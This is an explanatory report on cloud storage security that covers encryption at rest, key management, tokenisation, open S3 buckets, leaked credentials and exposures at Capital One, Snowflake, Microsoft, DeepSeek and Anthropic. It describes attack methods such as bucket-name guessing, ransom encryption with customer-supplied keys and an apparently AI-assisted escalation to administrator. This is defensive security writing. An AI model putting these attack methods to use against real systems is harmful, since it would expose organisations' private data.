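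People put such things in customer records for ordinary reasons, such as pasting a login into a support request to get a problem fixed. The login then sits in a sales database with its own users, suppliers and permissions, and the people who run the data warehouse may not know it is there. A company could have kept infostealers off all its computers and still have lost a Snowflake password this way. In 2025 a thief who found one could often have used it without a second factor, because Snowflake had not yet finished phasing out password-only sign-ins.

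## Why encryption at rest does not stop a thief with valid credentials

Capital One encrypted the files that Paige Thompson copied in 2019, and Snowflake encrypted the tables that thieves downloaded from its customers' accounts in 2024. In both cases, the thieves got readable records without breaking any encryption, because their requests passed the services' permission checks.

### How a service encrypts and decrypts a file

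Encryption scrambles data so that nobody can read it without the right key, which is a long secret number. Cloud storage services generally use at least two keys. A data key encrypts the file, and a master key encrypts the data key. Engineers call this envelope encryption.

AWS sets out the steps for files in S3 whose master keys are in its Key Management Service (KMS), a separate service that holds keys and uses them on request. An upload goes like this:

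1. The storage service asks KMS for a new data key.
2. KMS generates one and returns two copies, one readable and one encrypted with the master key.
3. The storage service encrypts the file with the readable copy, then erases that copy from its memory.
4. It stores the encrypted copy of the data key with the encrypted file.

When someone downloads a file, the storage service sends the encrypted data key back to KMS, which decrypts it with the master key and returns it. The storage service then decrypts the file, erases the decrypted data key again and sends the file to whoever asked for it.

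The copy of the data key stored next to the file is encrypted, and it is useless without the master key, which never leaves KMS's secure hardware. Only the data key has to be sent to KMS, and a 256-bit key is just 32 bytes long, while a checkpoint of a large AI model can take up several terabytes. If each file has its own data key, a leaked data key exposes only one file.

A service can add more layers by encrypting one key with another. But as AWS explains, "eventually, one key must remain in plaintext", because otherwise nobody could decrypt anything. A thief who can get the service to use that top key doesn't need to steal it.

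Since January 2023, S3 has automatically encrypted every new file. According to AWS's *Protecting data with server-side encryption*, users with permission to read a file see "no difference" between encrypted and unencrypted ones, and signed links work the same way for both. Customers' programs can therefore read encrypted files without being changed, and a thief with a program's credentials can read the same files.

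### What it does protect against

Someone who steals a disk from a data centre, or buys one that the provider failed to wipe, gets encrypted data. S3 uses a standard cipher with 256-bit keys, so there are about 10^77 possible keys. A machine that tried a billion billion keys per second would need more than 10^51 years to try them all.

Encryption at rest also protects against some insiders at the cloud provider. A technician who can copy disks but cannot use the key service cannot read the copied data. An employee who controls the decryption software is more dangerous, because that person might be able to make the service decrypt a file as if a customer had requested it. A customer's protection from insiders therefore depends on how well the provider separates those jobs.

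*Encryption At Rest*, by the software developer Simon Willison, summarises the security engineer Scott Arciszewski's view that disk encryption protects a powered-down disk "and little else". This slightly understates the protection in cloud storage, where the keys are in a separate service, but it is right about the thefts at Capital One and Snowflake, because none of the thieves went near a physical disk.

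### One encrypted file and four intruders

Suppose a company keeps its payroll in one encrypted file in S3. It can leave the file under a default key that AWS manages, or it can use a customer-managed key, an encryption key whose use the customer controls by separate permissions. What an intruder gets depends on that choice and on what they have stolen:

| What the intruder has | Key that protects the file | What the intruder gets |
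|---|---|---|
| The disk | Either | Scrambled data |
| A role that may read the file | AWS's default key | The payroll |
| A role that may read the file but not use the key | Customer-managed key | An error message |
| A role that may read the file and use the key | Customer-managed key | The payroll |

Encrypting a file with a default key does not stop an intruder whose role may read the file. AWS has two kinds of default key. The basic kind requires no key permissions. The other is in KMS and has its own policy, but the copy of that policy published by CloudQuery, a cloud software company, lets every identity in the account that may use S3 decrypt with the key. Advanced Web's *Encryption options for S3 objects* tested this second kind and found that it did not change who could read the file. Users with permission to read the file got it, and other users got an error. The only visible change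 was a charge for each encryption and decryption.

With a customer-managed key, AWS checks permission to read the file and permission to use the key. If the intruder's role lacks permission to use the key, the download fails without returning even the encrypted file. AWS decrypts the payroll file for an intruder whose role has both permissions, just as it does for the payroll program.

### The encryption at Capital One and Snowflake

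Capital One (2019) said that it encrypted its data as a standard practice, but that because of "the particular circumstances", "the unauthorized access also enabled the decrypting of data". It did not say what those circumstances were. If the files were under a default key, the permission of the firewall's role to read them was enough to decrypt them. If they were under customer-managed keys, somebody must also have given the role permission to use those keys. A source close to the investigation told Krebs on Security that the role could list and read the files in any bucket, but this does not show which kind of key the bank used.

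Snowflake encrypts all customer data by default, with four layers of keys. A root key protects a master key for each customer's account, which protects a key for each table, which protects a key for each file. Snowflake replaces its active keys once they are more than 30 days old, but this does not stop a thief who can log in. The oldest password in the 2024 thefts dated from November 2020, so on that schedule Snowflake would have replaced its keys about forty times while the customer kept the same password.

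Snowflake also sells a stronger option called Tri-Secret Secure, which combines a key that Snowflake holds with one that the customer controls. Snowflake counts the user's login as the third level of protection. It applies both keys automatically after a successful login, so a thief who logs in with a stolen password does not need to obtain either key.

### Separate permission to use the key

A customer-managed key helps most when an intruder steals the credential of a program that doesn't need the data. If Capital One had encrypted its credit card applications with such a key and not let the firewall's role use it, Thompson could have listed the buckets but her downloads would have failed. Customer-managed keys also offer some protection if somebody accidentally makes a bucket public. According to AWS, requests for files encrypted through KMS must be signed with valid credentials, so an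 anonymous visitor cannot download them. Signed links still work if whoever made the link has permission to use the key.

AWS's *How to use KMS and IAM to enable independent security controls* recommends that separate teams manage the bucket and the key. In its example, the bucket's administrators can change its settings but not open its files, and the key's administrators can decide who uses the key but cannot decrypt with it. The program that needs the files can use the bucket and the key but cannot manage either. A mistake by one team is then not enough to expose the data. Removing the program's permission to use the key cuts off its access to the data, even if its bucket permissions stay the same.

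This arrangement takes more work. AWS suggests the default key for customers who don't want to manage key policies, and many companies probably don't. A wrong key policy can stop a working program, and AWS charges for using KMS. AWS can cut the cost of KMS requests by up to 99 percent by reusing one key for a whole bucket for a limited time, but the key's log entries then name the bucket instead of the individual file. Investigators lose some detail about what an intruder opened, unless the customer also logs requests to the bucket.

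If a company makes a customer-managed key the default for an existing bucket, the files already there keep their old encryption until somebody rewrites them.

Companies can undo the separation in their other permission rules, which is its main weakness. The default policy for a customer-managed key in AWS lets the account's ordinary permission rules grant use of the key, so a role given permission to do everything in the account can use the key too. The key also doesn't stop an intruder who takes over the payroll program, because that program needs both permissions to work.

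### Tokenisation

Tokenisation, which protected most of the Social Security numbers at Capital One, replaces a sensitive value with a stand-in called a token. A separate system can convert the token back for programs that need the real value. Permission to open and decrypt a file does not include permission to use that system.

Capital One said it recovered tokenised values with a different method and keys from those it used for encryption, and that more than 99 percent of its Social Security numbers stayed safe. But tokenisation protects only the fields a company applies it to. FBI agent Martini recorded that the bank had not tokenised applicants' names, addresses, dates of birth or credit histories, so Thompson could read those.

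Some Social Security numbers that the bank meant to protect were also exposed. Schoening writes on a personal blog that the bank's policy did not require it to tokenise a field for employee IDs, and that some of those IDs were Social Security numbers. That would explain many of the roughly 140,000 exposed numbers that the bank first reported. In 2021 the bank identified 4,678 more customers whose numbers were in the copied data. A filing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* gives the new total of affected customers as 198,419.

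SecureWorld, a security news site, quoted a Capital One statement that its practice was to tokenise Social Insurance Numbers, Canada's equivalent of Social Security numbers. But about a million of them were exposed, and Schoening says the bank had not tokenised them. Perhaps the practice covered only some systems. To replace every number, a company first has to find every place where one appears, including fields meant for something else.

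Tokens have practical advantages over encrypted values. Capital One, which now sells a tokenisation product, points out that a token can keep the original's format, such as nine digits with dashes, so the database does not have to change. The same number can also produce the same token each time, so analysts can match records across tables and train machine-learning models on them. But a thief can also use the tokens to see which records belong to the same person, without knowing that person's number.

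The company also has to run the system that creates tokens and recovers the original values, and keep it fast enough for every program that needs it. That system becomes a target. Some token stores built with HashiCorp software can let an operator export the original values, so a thief with that operator's credentials would get them without touching the files.

### Encryption before upload

A customer can encrypt files on its own machines and upload only the encrypted copies. AWS's software for this also uses envelope encryption, with a new data key for each item and master keys that the customer chooses. The storage service then cannot decrypt the files. An intruder who can read the bucket gets only encrypted data, as does anyone who finds the bucket public or follows a leaked signed link.

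The drawback is that every program that reads the files needs the decryption software and access to the keys. The provider's own tools for searching or analysing files can no longer read them. A Snowflake customer that encrypted everything this way could not use Snowflake to add up its sales. A customer that loses the master key also loses the data.

An intruder who takes over a machine that decrypts the files can still read them. Applications can also decrypt data for the wrong person. Willison gives the example of an insurance customer who has gained access to the company's database. He can't read another customer's encrypted record, so he copies it over his own and logs in to the company's website as himself, and the site decrypts it for him.

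The usual fix is to tie each encrypted item to the place where it belongs. S3 does this for files encrypted through KMS. By default, it sends KMS the file's identifier along with the data key, and decryption fails unless the request includes the same identifier. Companies that write their own encryption have to remember to do something similar.

### Keys held outside the cloud

Some customers go further and keep the master key in hardware they run themselves, outside the provider's cloud. The cloud service then needs that hardware to decrypt data. This better protects the customer from the provider's staff and from a government that orders the provider to hand over data.

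Keeping the encryption key on the customer's own hardware does little against a thief with a valid credential, because the thief's request reaches that hardware by the same route as any other. It does let the customer stop all decryption by withdrawing the key. Snowflake customers can do something similar without outside hardware by keeping their part of a Tri-Secret Secure key in the key service of the cloud that hosts their account. If they withdraw it, according to Snowflake's *Data Encryption with Customer-Managed Keys*, Snowflake can no longer decrypt their data and stops any queries already running.

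An off switch helps only after somebody has noticed the theft, and it cannot recover data already copied. In 2024 many of Snowflake's customers learned of the thefts from Mandiant's warnings, weeks after the copying began. Using the switch also stops the customer's own work, so people may hesitate to use it on suspicion alone.

The same dependence makes outside keys risky even without a breach. AWS customers who keep keys outside its cloud are responsible for keeping them available and not losing them. Snowflake can keep working for up to 10 minutes without a customer's key, then all operations on that customer's data stop. A customer that permanently loses its key also loses its data. Tri-Secret Secure is available only in one of Snowflake's more expensive editions.

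### Decryption only inside attested hardware

Confidential computing protects data while a program is using it. The processor isolates and encrypts the program's memory so that the server's administrators, its operating system and the cloud provider cannot read it. The processor can also attest to what it is running by calculating a fingerprint of the loaded software and signing it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.

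A customer can write the approved software's fingerprint into the rules for a master key. The key service then releases a data key only to a server that presents a valid signature for that software. A thief fails this check if they copy the program's credential to another computer or install different software on the original server.

This is the only measure described here that can keep the data from someone who has the right role and all its permissions. However, it requires processors that support it, including AI chips if the protected data is a model. Encrypting data as it moves between chips takes some time. Every software update changes the fingerprint, so the customer has to approve each new version. Engineers also can't easily look inside a running program to find out why it failed.

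The approved software may also have flaws. If an outsider can exploit one to make the software send out a file, the processor's protections will not prevent it. Customers also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Researchers have extracted secrets from some of these processors by attaching cheap equipment to a server's memory, though this requires physical access to the server.

### Why weights are hard to protect this way

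A processor needs unencrypted weights to run a model, because it multiplies the user's input by them in a long series of calculations. Methods for calculating with encrypted numbers exist, but they are far too slow for large models. Training also needs unencrypted weights, because each step adjusts them slightly. So a lab can keep weights encrypted in storage, but it must give some programs permission to decrypt them.

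The programs that train, test and serve a model all need that permission. If they share one role, a thief can get the same access by stealing a credential from the least protected program. Giving each program its own role, with access only to the models it needs, would limit what a thief could reach with one stolen credential.

Tokenisation can't protect model weights, because the whole file is valuable and replacing its numbers would break the model. Encrypting the weights before upload protects them from an intruder who can only read the bucket, but the servers that run the model still have to decrypt them. Once a server has loaded the model, the readable weights are in its memory and often on its local disk. An intruder who controls that server can copy them without making a request to the storage service or the key service.

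Theft of weights is also harder to recognise from storage logs than the thefts from Snowflake's customers, in which the thieves opened an unusual number of tables. A server that runs a model normally reads the complete set of weights every time it starts, so a thief's request for all of them may look ordinary. The lab therefore has to check other details, such as which machine sent the request and whether that machine was due to start a model.

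A lab could still protect its weights with a customer-managed key used for nothing else, and deny that key to web firewalls, staff accounts and everything else that doesn't run models. A stolen role like the one at Capital One then couldn't decrypt the weights, and an attacker would have to reach a machine or account that works with the model. Requiring attested hardware for decryption would stop the attacker from using that machine's credentials to decrypt the weights somewhere else.

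### Thieves who encrypt the files themselves

Thieves have also used cloud encryption to lock customers out of their own files. In *Abusing AWS Native Services* (January 2025), the security company Halcyon described a group it called Codefinger, which used customers' leaked or stolen AWS keys that had permission to read and write files in their buckets. The group encrypted the files with its own encryption key and demanded a ransom for it. Halcyon knew of two victims at the time.

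The group encrypted the files without exploiting a flaw in AWS, using an S3 feature that had let customers supply their own encryption key with each request since 2014. AWS uses such a key to encrypt or decrypt the file and does not store it. Its logs keep only a kind of fingerprint, which nobody can use to reconstruct the key. The feature was designed for customers who did not want AWS to hold their keys, but it also left AWS unable to decrypt the victims' files. The group set the files to be deleted within seven days to pressure the victims into paying.

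Victims who had kept older versions of their files could restore them, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Amazon Web Services S3 Buckets* (2025). That works only if the stolen credential cannot delete those versions. For an AI lab, the risk extends to credentials that can write to storage, even if their owners never release a model. A thief who encrypted the only copies of a model's checkpoints could delay its training without taking the weights.

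In April 2026 AWS began turning off encryption with customer-supplied keys by default in all new buckets, according to *Amazon S3 starts rolling out new security best practice* (2026). It also turned the feature off for new files in existing buckets, but only in accounts that had no files encrypted this way. In accounts that did, AWS left existing buckets unchanged, so a thief with a stolen access key and the right permissions could still use the feature for this kind of extortion unless the customer has blocked it.

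## Storage buckets left open to the public

Anyone can copy files from a public bucket without credentials, whereas Paige Thompson and the Snowflake thieves needed valid ones. S3's basic encryption at rest does not prevent this copying.

Many companies make buckets public on purpose, for instance to serve the pictures on a website. Private files are exposed when somebody opens the wrong bucket or puts the files in a public one.

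### How a bucket becomes public

New S3 buckets have always been private, so somebody has to change a setting to open one. The older way to do this is with an access list, which attaches to a bucket or a single file and grants permissions to particular accounts or predefined groups. One of those groups is everyone on the internet. Another is called "authenticated users", which an administrator could easily take to mean the company's own staff. Censys' *It's Raining Buckets* explains that this group includes anyone with an AWS account, and a basic account is free.

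The other way a bucket becomes public is through a policy that gives everyone access. One rule in the policy can cover every file in the bucket, including files added later, whereas an access list has to be set on each file separately.

Many companies create buckets from templates, files that list the settings for the provider's software to apply. A public setting in a template carries over to every bucket built from it, so the person who creates a public bucket may never have thought about who can read it.

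Listing, reading and writing are separate permissions. A visitor with list permission can see the name of every file in a bucket, while one with only read permission must already know a file's name to open it. Write permission lets strangers replace files. In February 2018 the Los Angeles Times was serving its readers a script that used their computers to mine cryptocurrency, because anyone could overwrite files in a bucket that held parts of its website. *There's a Hole in that Bucket!* (Continella, Polino and colleagues, 2018) mentions this case and more than 50 others in which well-meaning strangers had left text files in writable buckets to warn the owners.

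### How outsiders find a bucket

AWS doesn't publish a list of buckets, but each bucket has a unique name that forms part of its web address, so anyone who guesses the name has the address. AWS also responds differently depending on whether a bucket is public, private or non-existent, so a guesser can learn that a bucket exists even if it is private.

Bucket names can be up to 64 characters long, which allows about 10^101 of them, far too many to try. Cable, Gregory and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Stratosphere* that people choose bucket names much as they choose passwords, using ordinary words and predictable patterns. They adapted password-cracking methods to learn those patterns from real names and generate likely new ones. Their software found 5.3 times more buckets with potentially sensitive files than an earlier scanner that mostly found buckets with names of three or four characters.

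Some of the real names came from records of internet address lookups, which contain a bucket's name whenever somebody visits it. Others came from code published on GitHub, which contained the names of 4,444 existing buckets, 850 of them public.

An obscure name gives a public bucket little protection. Cable and colleagues found that public buckets with sensitive files or dangerous permissions were twice as likely as other public buckets to have hard-to-guess names. Some owners may have been relying on the name to keep people out.

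In one experiment, researchers set up 35 open buckets as decoys. Strangers visited within 24 hours, but AWS took four months to warn the researchers that the buckets were open. In a larger experiment, researchers at two University of California campuses set up hundreds of decoys. APNIC's *Using honeybuckets to characterize cloud storage scanning in the wild* (2024) reports that visitors found them by guessing their exact names, not by coming across their addresses. A predictable bucket name may therefore be riskier than an accidentally published address.

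GrayhatWarfare is a search engine that scans for open buckets and lets users search the files in them by name, so they don't have to guess bucket names.

### Exposures in 2017, 2025 and 2026

In 2017 an open bucket exposed about 6 million records on customers of the American phone company Verizon. Censys dates the first report to June 13 and the fix to June 22.

On August 26, 2025, researchers at the security company UpGuard found a public S3 bucket containing 273,160 forms, about 210 gigabytes of data. UpGuard's *Unclaimed Property* (2025) says that each form documented one transfer through NACH, a system that Indian banks use for bulk payments such as salaries and loan repayments. The forms showed full bank account numbers and transfer amounts, and many also had names, phone numbers and email addresses. UpGuard downloaded a sample of 55,000 forms and found 38 banks and lenders in it. The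 oldest form dated from April 10, and about 3,000 new ones arrived every day.

UpGuard could not tell from the bucket's contents who owned it. It first wrote to Aye Finance, a small-business lender that appeared on nearly 60 percent of the sampled forms, and received only an automated message. It then contacted the organisation that runs NACH and, on September 2, India's government cybersecurity agency. By September 4 somebody had closed the bucket.

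The Indian financial technology company Nupay said the bucket was its own only after UpGuard published its findings. A firm of that name had appeared on about half a percent of the sampled forms, so the most common name on the forms was not the owner's. Nupay blamed a gap in the bucket's configuration and said most of the files were test records. UpGuard replied that only a few hundred looked like test data, according to SC Media's *Unsecured cloud server exposes Indian bank transfer records*. It also asked how Nupay could know that nobody else had opened the files, since Nupay had never asked which network addresses UpGuard's researchers used. Without those addresses, Nupay would have had trouble telling the researchers' downloads from a thief's.

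Data is often stored in a bucket that belongs to another organization. *Tigerfish Exposed Police Transcripts in a Public S3 Bucket* (Ofonagoro, November 2026) reported that the transcription company Tigerfish had exposed police interview transcripts and body-camera footage. A police force could have secured all its own storage and still had its interviews exposed this way.

### How many buckets are open

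Continella and colleagues made the first large survey of storage buckets. They found bucket names by guessing, by searching for links on the home pages of the million most popular websites, and from records of address lookups. Of the 240,461 buckets they had found by June 2018, 11.01 percent let anyone list the files, 8.46 percent let anyone read them and 2.29 percent let anyone write to them. They tested read access by checking, without downloading anything, whether the service would send a random sample of files from each listable bucket.

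Those percentages describe buckets that researchers could find, which may differ from the rest. Cable and colleagues, by guessing bucket names better, found 2.1 million buckets at Amazon, Google and Alibaba. File names typical of private keys, database copies and other sensitive material appeared in 10.6 percent of the public buckets. The problem at AWS also seemed to be growing. Buckets that had changed in the past year were on average four times as likely to be vulnerable as buckets that had changed in the past ten years.

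Later studies mostly count open buckets and don't estimate what share of all buckets is open. *The File That Contained the Keys Has Been Removed* (El Yadmani, Gadyatskaya and Zhauniarovich, 2025) used GrayhatWarfare's index, whose total fell from about 648,000 open buckets in July 2023 to 417,000 that September, then rose to 453,000 by January 2024. Owners close buckets between scans, and GrayhatWarfare removes entries on request, so these swings are weak evidence of whether companies are getting more careful.

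*What's Inside the World's Open Buckets* (Zukas, 2026), the newest count, comes from a company that sells VPN software. It reported 535,480 listable buckets at five providers as of March 2026, containing 19.6 billion files. Cyble, a security company, reported a similar number of buckets in August 2024 but 200 billion exposed files, about ten times as many, so file counts evidently vary widely by source.

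All these totals include buckets that are open on purpose. El Yadmani and colleagues sampled 1,600 of the open buckets and found that ordinary pictures were the most common type of file at every provider.

### Amazon's new defaults

Amazon first tried warning customers by email. After an exposure that affected millions of customers of the publisher Dow Jones, it wrote to the administrator of every AWS account that had a public bucket, according to the Australian computer emergency team AusCERT. Amazon asked them to review their buckets and acknowledged that some customers had good reasons to keep them open.

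In 2018 Amazon added Block Public Access, a setting that overrides access lists and policies that would make a bucket public. If an administrator tries to attach a public policy while the block is on, AWS rejects it with an error. From 2021 customers could also turn off access lists. Both settings became the default for buckets created through AWS's web pages, but not for those created by scripts and templates, so companies that automated their storage could miss these protections.

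AWS closed that gap in April 2023 by applying both defaults to every new bucket, however it was created. In *Heads-Up*, AWS told customers to review their scripts and templates, because any that relied on public buckets would need changes.

AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022) states, "There is no change for existing buckets." Closing all the public ones would have broken every website that used one, and AWS could not tell which buckets were public by mistake. A public bucket that its owner had forgotten about in 2022 could therefore still be open in 2026. Some buckets stay open even after their owners go out of business. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Data on the Danger of Publicly Exposed S3 Buckets* mentions Reindeer, a defunct marketing company that left 50,000 customer files in an open bucket.

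Owners can also remove the block from a new bucket if they have the required permission, and anyone who runs a public website from S3 may have reason to. After that, AWS does not stop a colleague from adding private files to the same bucket. The oldest form in the Indian bucket was dated two years after the defaults changed, so either Nupay was using an old bucket or somebody had turned the protection off.

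AWS accounted for about 70 percent of the open buckets in the January 2024 index, Google Cloud for 16 percent and Microsoft Azure for 12 percent. Comparitech's *Google Cloud Buckets vulnerable* tested 2,064 Google buckets and found that outsiders could get into 131, or about 6 percent.

Companies that build AI systems are not obviously more careful, and Microsoft is among those that have exposed data through their storage settings. Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing AI Workloads in AWS* quotes a 2025 finding by the security company Tenable about customers of Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models. Fourteen percent of them had at least one bucket of AI training data without an explicit block on public access. A bucket without the block stays private until somebody opens it, but a single mistaken policy is enough to expose it.

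### Keys in open buckets

A public bucket normally exposes only its own files. If one of those files contains a working key, a stranger can use it to log in to the company's account and reach storage that the company kept private.

In early 2024, El Yadmani and colleagues downloaded about 9 million files from open buckets, limited to ten file types in which programmers tend to keep settings, and searched the text for anything that looked like a key. They checked with each service whether the key still worked, without using it to open any data. They found 215 working secrets, including 100 AWS keys, 32 for Google Cloud and 6 for OpenAI's services.

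Only about one distinct file in 28,000 contained a working secret. But the researchers counted just the keys they could test harmlessly, so the real total is higher, and a thief needs only one. Env files, which hold settings that programs read when they start, were the richest source, with working secrets in about one of every 230 distinct files.

Zukas gives a far larger figure of 685,047 credential and key files in open buckets in 2026. That count is based on file type alone, since nobody opened the files, so it will include some certificates, which can be harmless to publish, and some keys that expired long ago.

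Many old keys still work, however. Datadog reports that 30 percent of AWS users with an active access key have one more than three years old, up from 20 percent in 2023.

After a leak, the owner has to close the bucket and revoke the key, because strangers may already have copied the key. El Yadmani and colleagues, with help from a volunteer security group, reported 160 of the leaks to the owners, who fixed 95. Some of the other owners closed the bucket but left the key working.

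### From an open bucket to administrator in eight minutes

On November 28, 2025, an intruder used keys from public buckets to take over a company's AWS account. Sysdig, which sells cloud security software, observed the attack and described it in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026), without naming the victim.

The buckets held reference documents for AI models to look up while answering questions. The bucket names followed the conventions of common AI tools, and the intruder had been searching for such names. The documents included test credentials for a user account that the company had probably created to automate its work with Bedrock.

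This user was not an administrator, but it could read settings across most of the account and change the code of small programs that AWS runs on demand. One of these programs ran under a role with administrator rights. The intruder first tried and failed to take on roles with names like "sysadmin", then rewrote the program to issue new keys for another user. The first user the intruder targeted had "admin" in its name but no administrator rights. A later version of the program succeeded, eight minutes after the intruder stole the credentials.

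The intruder then spread its activity over 19 identities, which made it harder to track and lock out. It copied stored passwords, logs, program code and internal data from the company's private buckets. It also listed the account's customised AI models and training jobs, ran nine AI models at the company's expense, and rented a server with AI chips for $32.77 an hour. It shut the server down after five minutes, for unclear reasons.

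Brucato and Clark concluded, partly from the intruder's speed, that the intruder was using a language model to write code and make decisions. The intruder wrote a working program with thorough error handling within those eight minutes. The intruder also tried to enter accounts with numbers that counted up or down, and one script tried to download code from a nonexistent GitHub page under Anthropic's name. Language models often invent details like these. A person using ready-made tools might have been as fast, but would have been less likely to make those mistakes.

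A faster attack leaves a company less time to respond. Capital One had a month to catch Thompson between her first visit to its buckets and her return. By contrast, a security team that checks its alerts once an hour would have found that this intruder already had administrator access.

Brucato and Clark recommend temporary credentials, least privilege, and limits on who can change a program's code. With those limits, the intruder might have been able to use the test user's keys to look around the account and run a few AI models, but not to issue itself an administrator's keys.

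## Microsoft's 38-terabyte link and other exposures at AI developers

In June 2023 Wiz, a cloud security company, found that anyone could read and overwrite 38 terabytes of private files belonging to Microsoft's AI research division. The storage account was private, but Microsoft's researchers had posted a signed link on the code-sharing site GitHub so that others could download some open models, and the link gave access to the whole account.

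### What the researchers meant to share

The models were for image recognition, and the researchers had trained many of them to withstand small, deliberate changes to a picture. Microsoft's *Adversarial robustness as a prior for better transfer learning* announced that anyone could download them, and the project's GitHub page gave an Azure address for the files.

A signed Azure link can cover one file, one container (Azure's name for a bucket) or a whole storage account, which can hold any number of containers. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, Microsoft's link gave full control over the whole account. Clicking it would have downloaded only a model, but the string of characters at the end of the address that granted the permission would also have worked with the address of any other file in the account.

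Those files included backups of two employees' workstations, where Wiz found passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys, and more than 30,000 internal Microsoft Teams messages from 359 employees. Two backups would not normally fill 38 terabytes, so much of the account probably held other data. Neither company reported finding unreleased weights or private training data there.

The first link, published on July 20, 2020, was due to expire on October 5, 2021. On October 6, 2021, somebody replaced it with one that was valid until October 6, 2051. Perhaps the downloads had stopped working and the researchers didn't want that to happen again. A signed link was an odd choice for files that they wanted everyone to have indefinitely. A public container with only the models in it would have shared them without exposing anything else.

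### Why the account looked private

An administrator who checked the account's settings would have seen a private account, because Azure did not allow anonymous requests to it. Azure does not treat a request made with a signed link as anonymous.

Sivakumaran explains in *Delete and ReSAStore* how Azure checks such a link. The link ends with a signature, which the creator's computer calculates from the link's terms and a secret key. For an account-wide link, the secret key is the storage account's own key. When a request arrives, Azure repeats the calculation and checks that the signatures match, that the link has not expired, and that it covers the requested file.

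Azure takes no part in creating such a link, so it has no record of it. Administrators cannot list the links in circulation or see who made them. They can log which links people use, but they have to turn on logging for each storage account and pay for it, and unused links will not appear in the logs. Microsoft's *Create SAS token*, an entry in the company's catalogue of attack techniques, describes intruders who make long-lasting links to keep their access to an account.

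Cancelling an account-wide link is also awkward, because the owner has to replace the account's key, which cancels every other link signed with that key and can break programs that use it. Owners can tie a narrower type of Azure link to a stored policy and cancel the link by deleting the policy, but account-wide links do not support this, according to Microsoft's *Delegate access by using a shared access signature*. Deleting the exposed files may not help for long either, because Sivakumaran found that if somebody deletes a container and later creates another with the same name, old links to the first one open the second.

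### What write access would have allowed

Full control meant that a stranger could have deleted or replaced the published models. Because of the files' format, a replacement could have been used to attack the people who downloaded it.

The model files used pickle, a common Python format for saving data. A pickle file can contain instructions that run when somebody opens it. The GitHub page told users to download a model and load it with a script, so an attacker who swapped the file could have run code on the computers of people who thought they were getting a model from Microsoft. The attacker could then have looked for those users' cloud credentials. Many of the users were presumably AI researchers.

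The researchers could have published a fingerprint of each file on GitHub, where the link gave no write access, and users who checked it would have noticed if a file had been replaced. An attacker could also have changed a model's weights without adding any code, which would have been harder for users to notice when running the model.

Nobody has reported that this happened. Trend Micro, another security company, found a similar link at Microsoft that could have let an attacker replace software that Microsoft offered for download.

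### Microsoft's account and Wiz's account

Wiz reported the link on June 22, 2023, and Microsoft cancelled it two days later. Both companies published their accounts on September 18. They agree on the cause but differ on how serious the exposure was.

Microsoft (2023) said the exposed data included backups of two former employees' workstations and their Teams messages with colleagues. This fits Wiz's count of 359 people, since a backup of one person's messages includes what others wrote to them. Microsoft said that no customer data was exposed and that the link put no other internal services at risk. It called the link "overly-permissive" but did not mention that it allowed files to be overwritten, that the data totaled 38 terabytes, or that the data included passwords and keys.

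Microsoft's assurance about other services is hard to reconcile with the passwords that Wiz found, unless those passwords no longer worked. That is possible, because the two employees had left the company by the time Microsoft wrote its account, but Microsoft did not offer this explanation.

A Microsoft spokesperson said the company's investigation "did not identify any other unintended access", according to TechTarget's *Microsoft AI researchers mistakenly expose 38 TB of data*. The strength of this evidence depends on the records Microsoft had. According to Wiz, Azure by default keeps summary figures on a storage account's use for up to 93 days, but the links had been public for almost three years. Microsoft may have kept fuller logs, but its account does not describe them.

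The companies also disagreed about how much Azure itself was to blame. Microsoft said there was no flaw in Azure Storage or in signed links, and that an owner can cancel a link at any time by replacing the key. Wiz argued that account-wide links are too hard to track and cancel to share safely with outsiders. Wiz gains from this warning because it sells software that finds such links, but Microsoft's own documents support Wiz on the technical points.

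Microsoft disclosed that its own scans had found the link but wrongly recorded it as a false alarm. These scans regularly search the full history of its public GitHub repositories for leaked credentials. Microsoft said it had fixed the cause of the error, and it extended a separate check that GitHub runs on all public code. That check had looked for links to obviously sensitive files, such as private keys, and now also looks for links with excessive permissions or lifetimes.

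### Limits on signed links since 2023

Azure customers can now set a maximum lifetime for links to a storage account. They can also choose whether Azure blocks requests made with longer-lived links or only logs them (Microsoft, *Configure an expiration policy for shared access signatures*). Logging is the default, so a 30-year link can still work in an account that has a limit.

Microsoft recommends a different type of link, signed with a key tied to the creator's login and valid for at most seven days. *Restrict usage of user delegation SAS to an Entra ID identity* (ellievail, 2026) announced a test version that works only for one named person or program, who must also log in. A stranger who found such a link on a public web page could not use it. Researchers also could not use one to offer a model to the public, so it does not replace the kind of link that caused the exposure.

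Attackers still search public code, including old versions of files, for storage keys and signed links, according to Microsoft (2025). A programmer who deletes a link from the current version of a file therefore also has to cancel the link.

### DeepSeek's open database

In January 2025, as the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was drawing worldwide attention for its R1 model, Wiz examined the company's public web addresses and within minutes found a database that anyone could open without a password. Wiz reported that one table contained more than a million log entries going back to January 6, with users' chats, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems in plain text.

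Wiz had found about 30 addresses belonging to DeepSeek, most of them harmless. The database was reachable at two of them. One began with "dev", so it may have been a development system that nobody meant to put online. A visitor could type queries into a web page and had full control of the database, so they could have changed or deleted its contents.

DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz reported it. Fortune (2025) based its coverage of the exposure on Wiz's findings, and there is no public evidence that anyone else copied the data. Wiz only listed what the database contained, but warned that, depending on the database's settings, a visitor might also have been able to read files from the server.

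Wiz did not report finding weights, and DeepSeek had already published the weights of its main models. But AI companies can also use users' chats to train later models. Whether or not DeepSeek planned to do so, a thief could have collected many real conversations, along with keys that might have given access to other systems.

### Anthropic's drafts and source code

On March 26, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* that outsiders could open close to 3,000 unpublished files connected to Anthropic's blog. Anthropic kept the images, documents and posts for its website in one central store, which answered requests without requiring a login. Files added to the store were public unless somebody marked them private, whereas new S3 buckets are private by default.

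Many of the files were unused banners and logos. Others included a draft announcement of an unreleased model called Mythos, though not the model's weights, as well as plans for a private retreat for chief executives and an image whose title referred to an employee's parental leave. Anthropic closed the store after Fortune contacted it that day. It confirmed the exposure to Fortune (2026) and blamed "human error" in the settings of its publishing software. It said the files did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems or customer data, and nothing in the reporting contradicts this.

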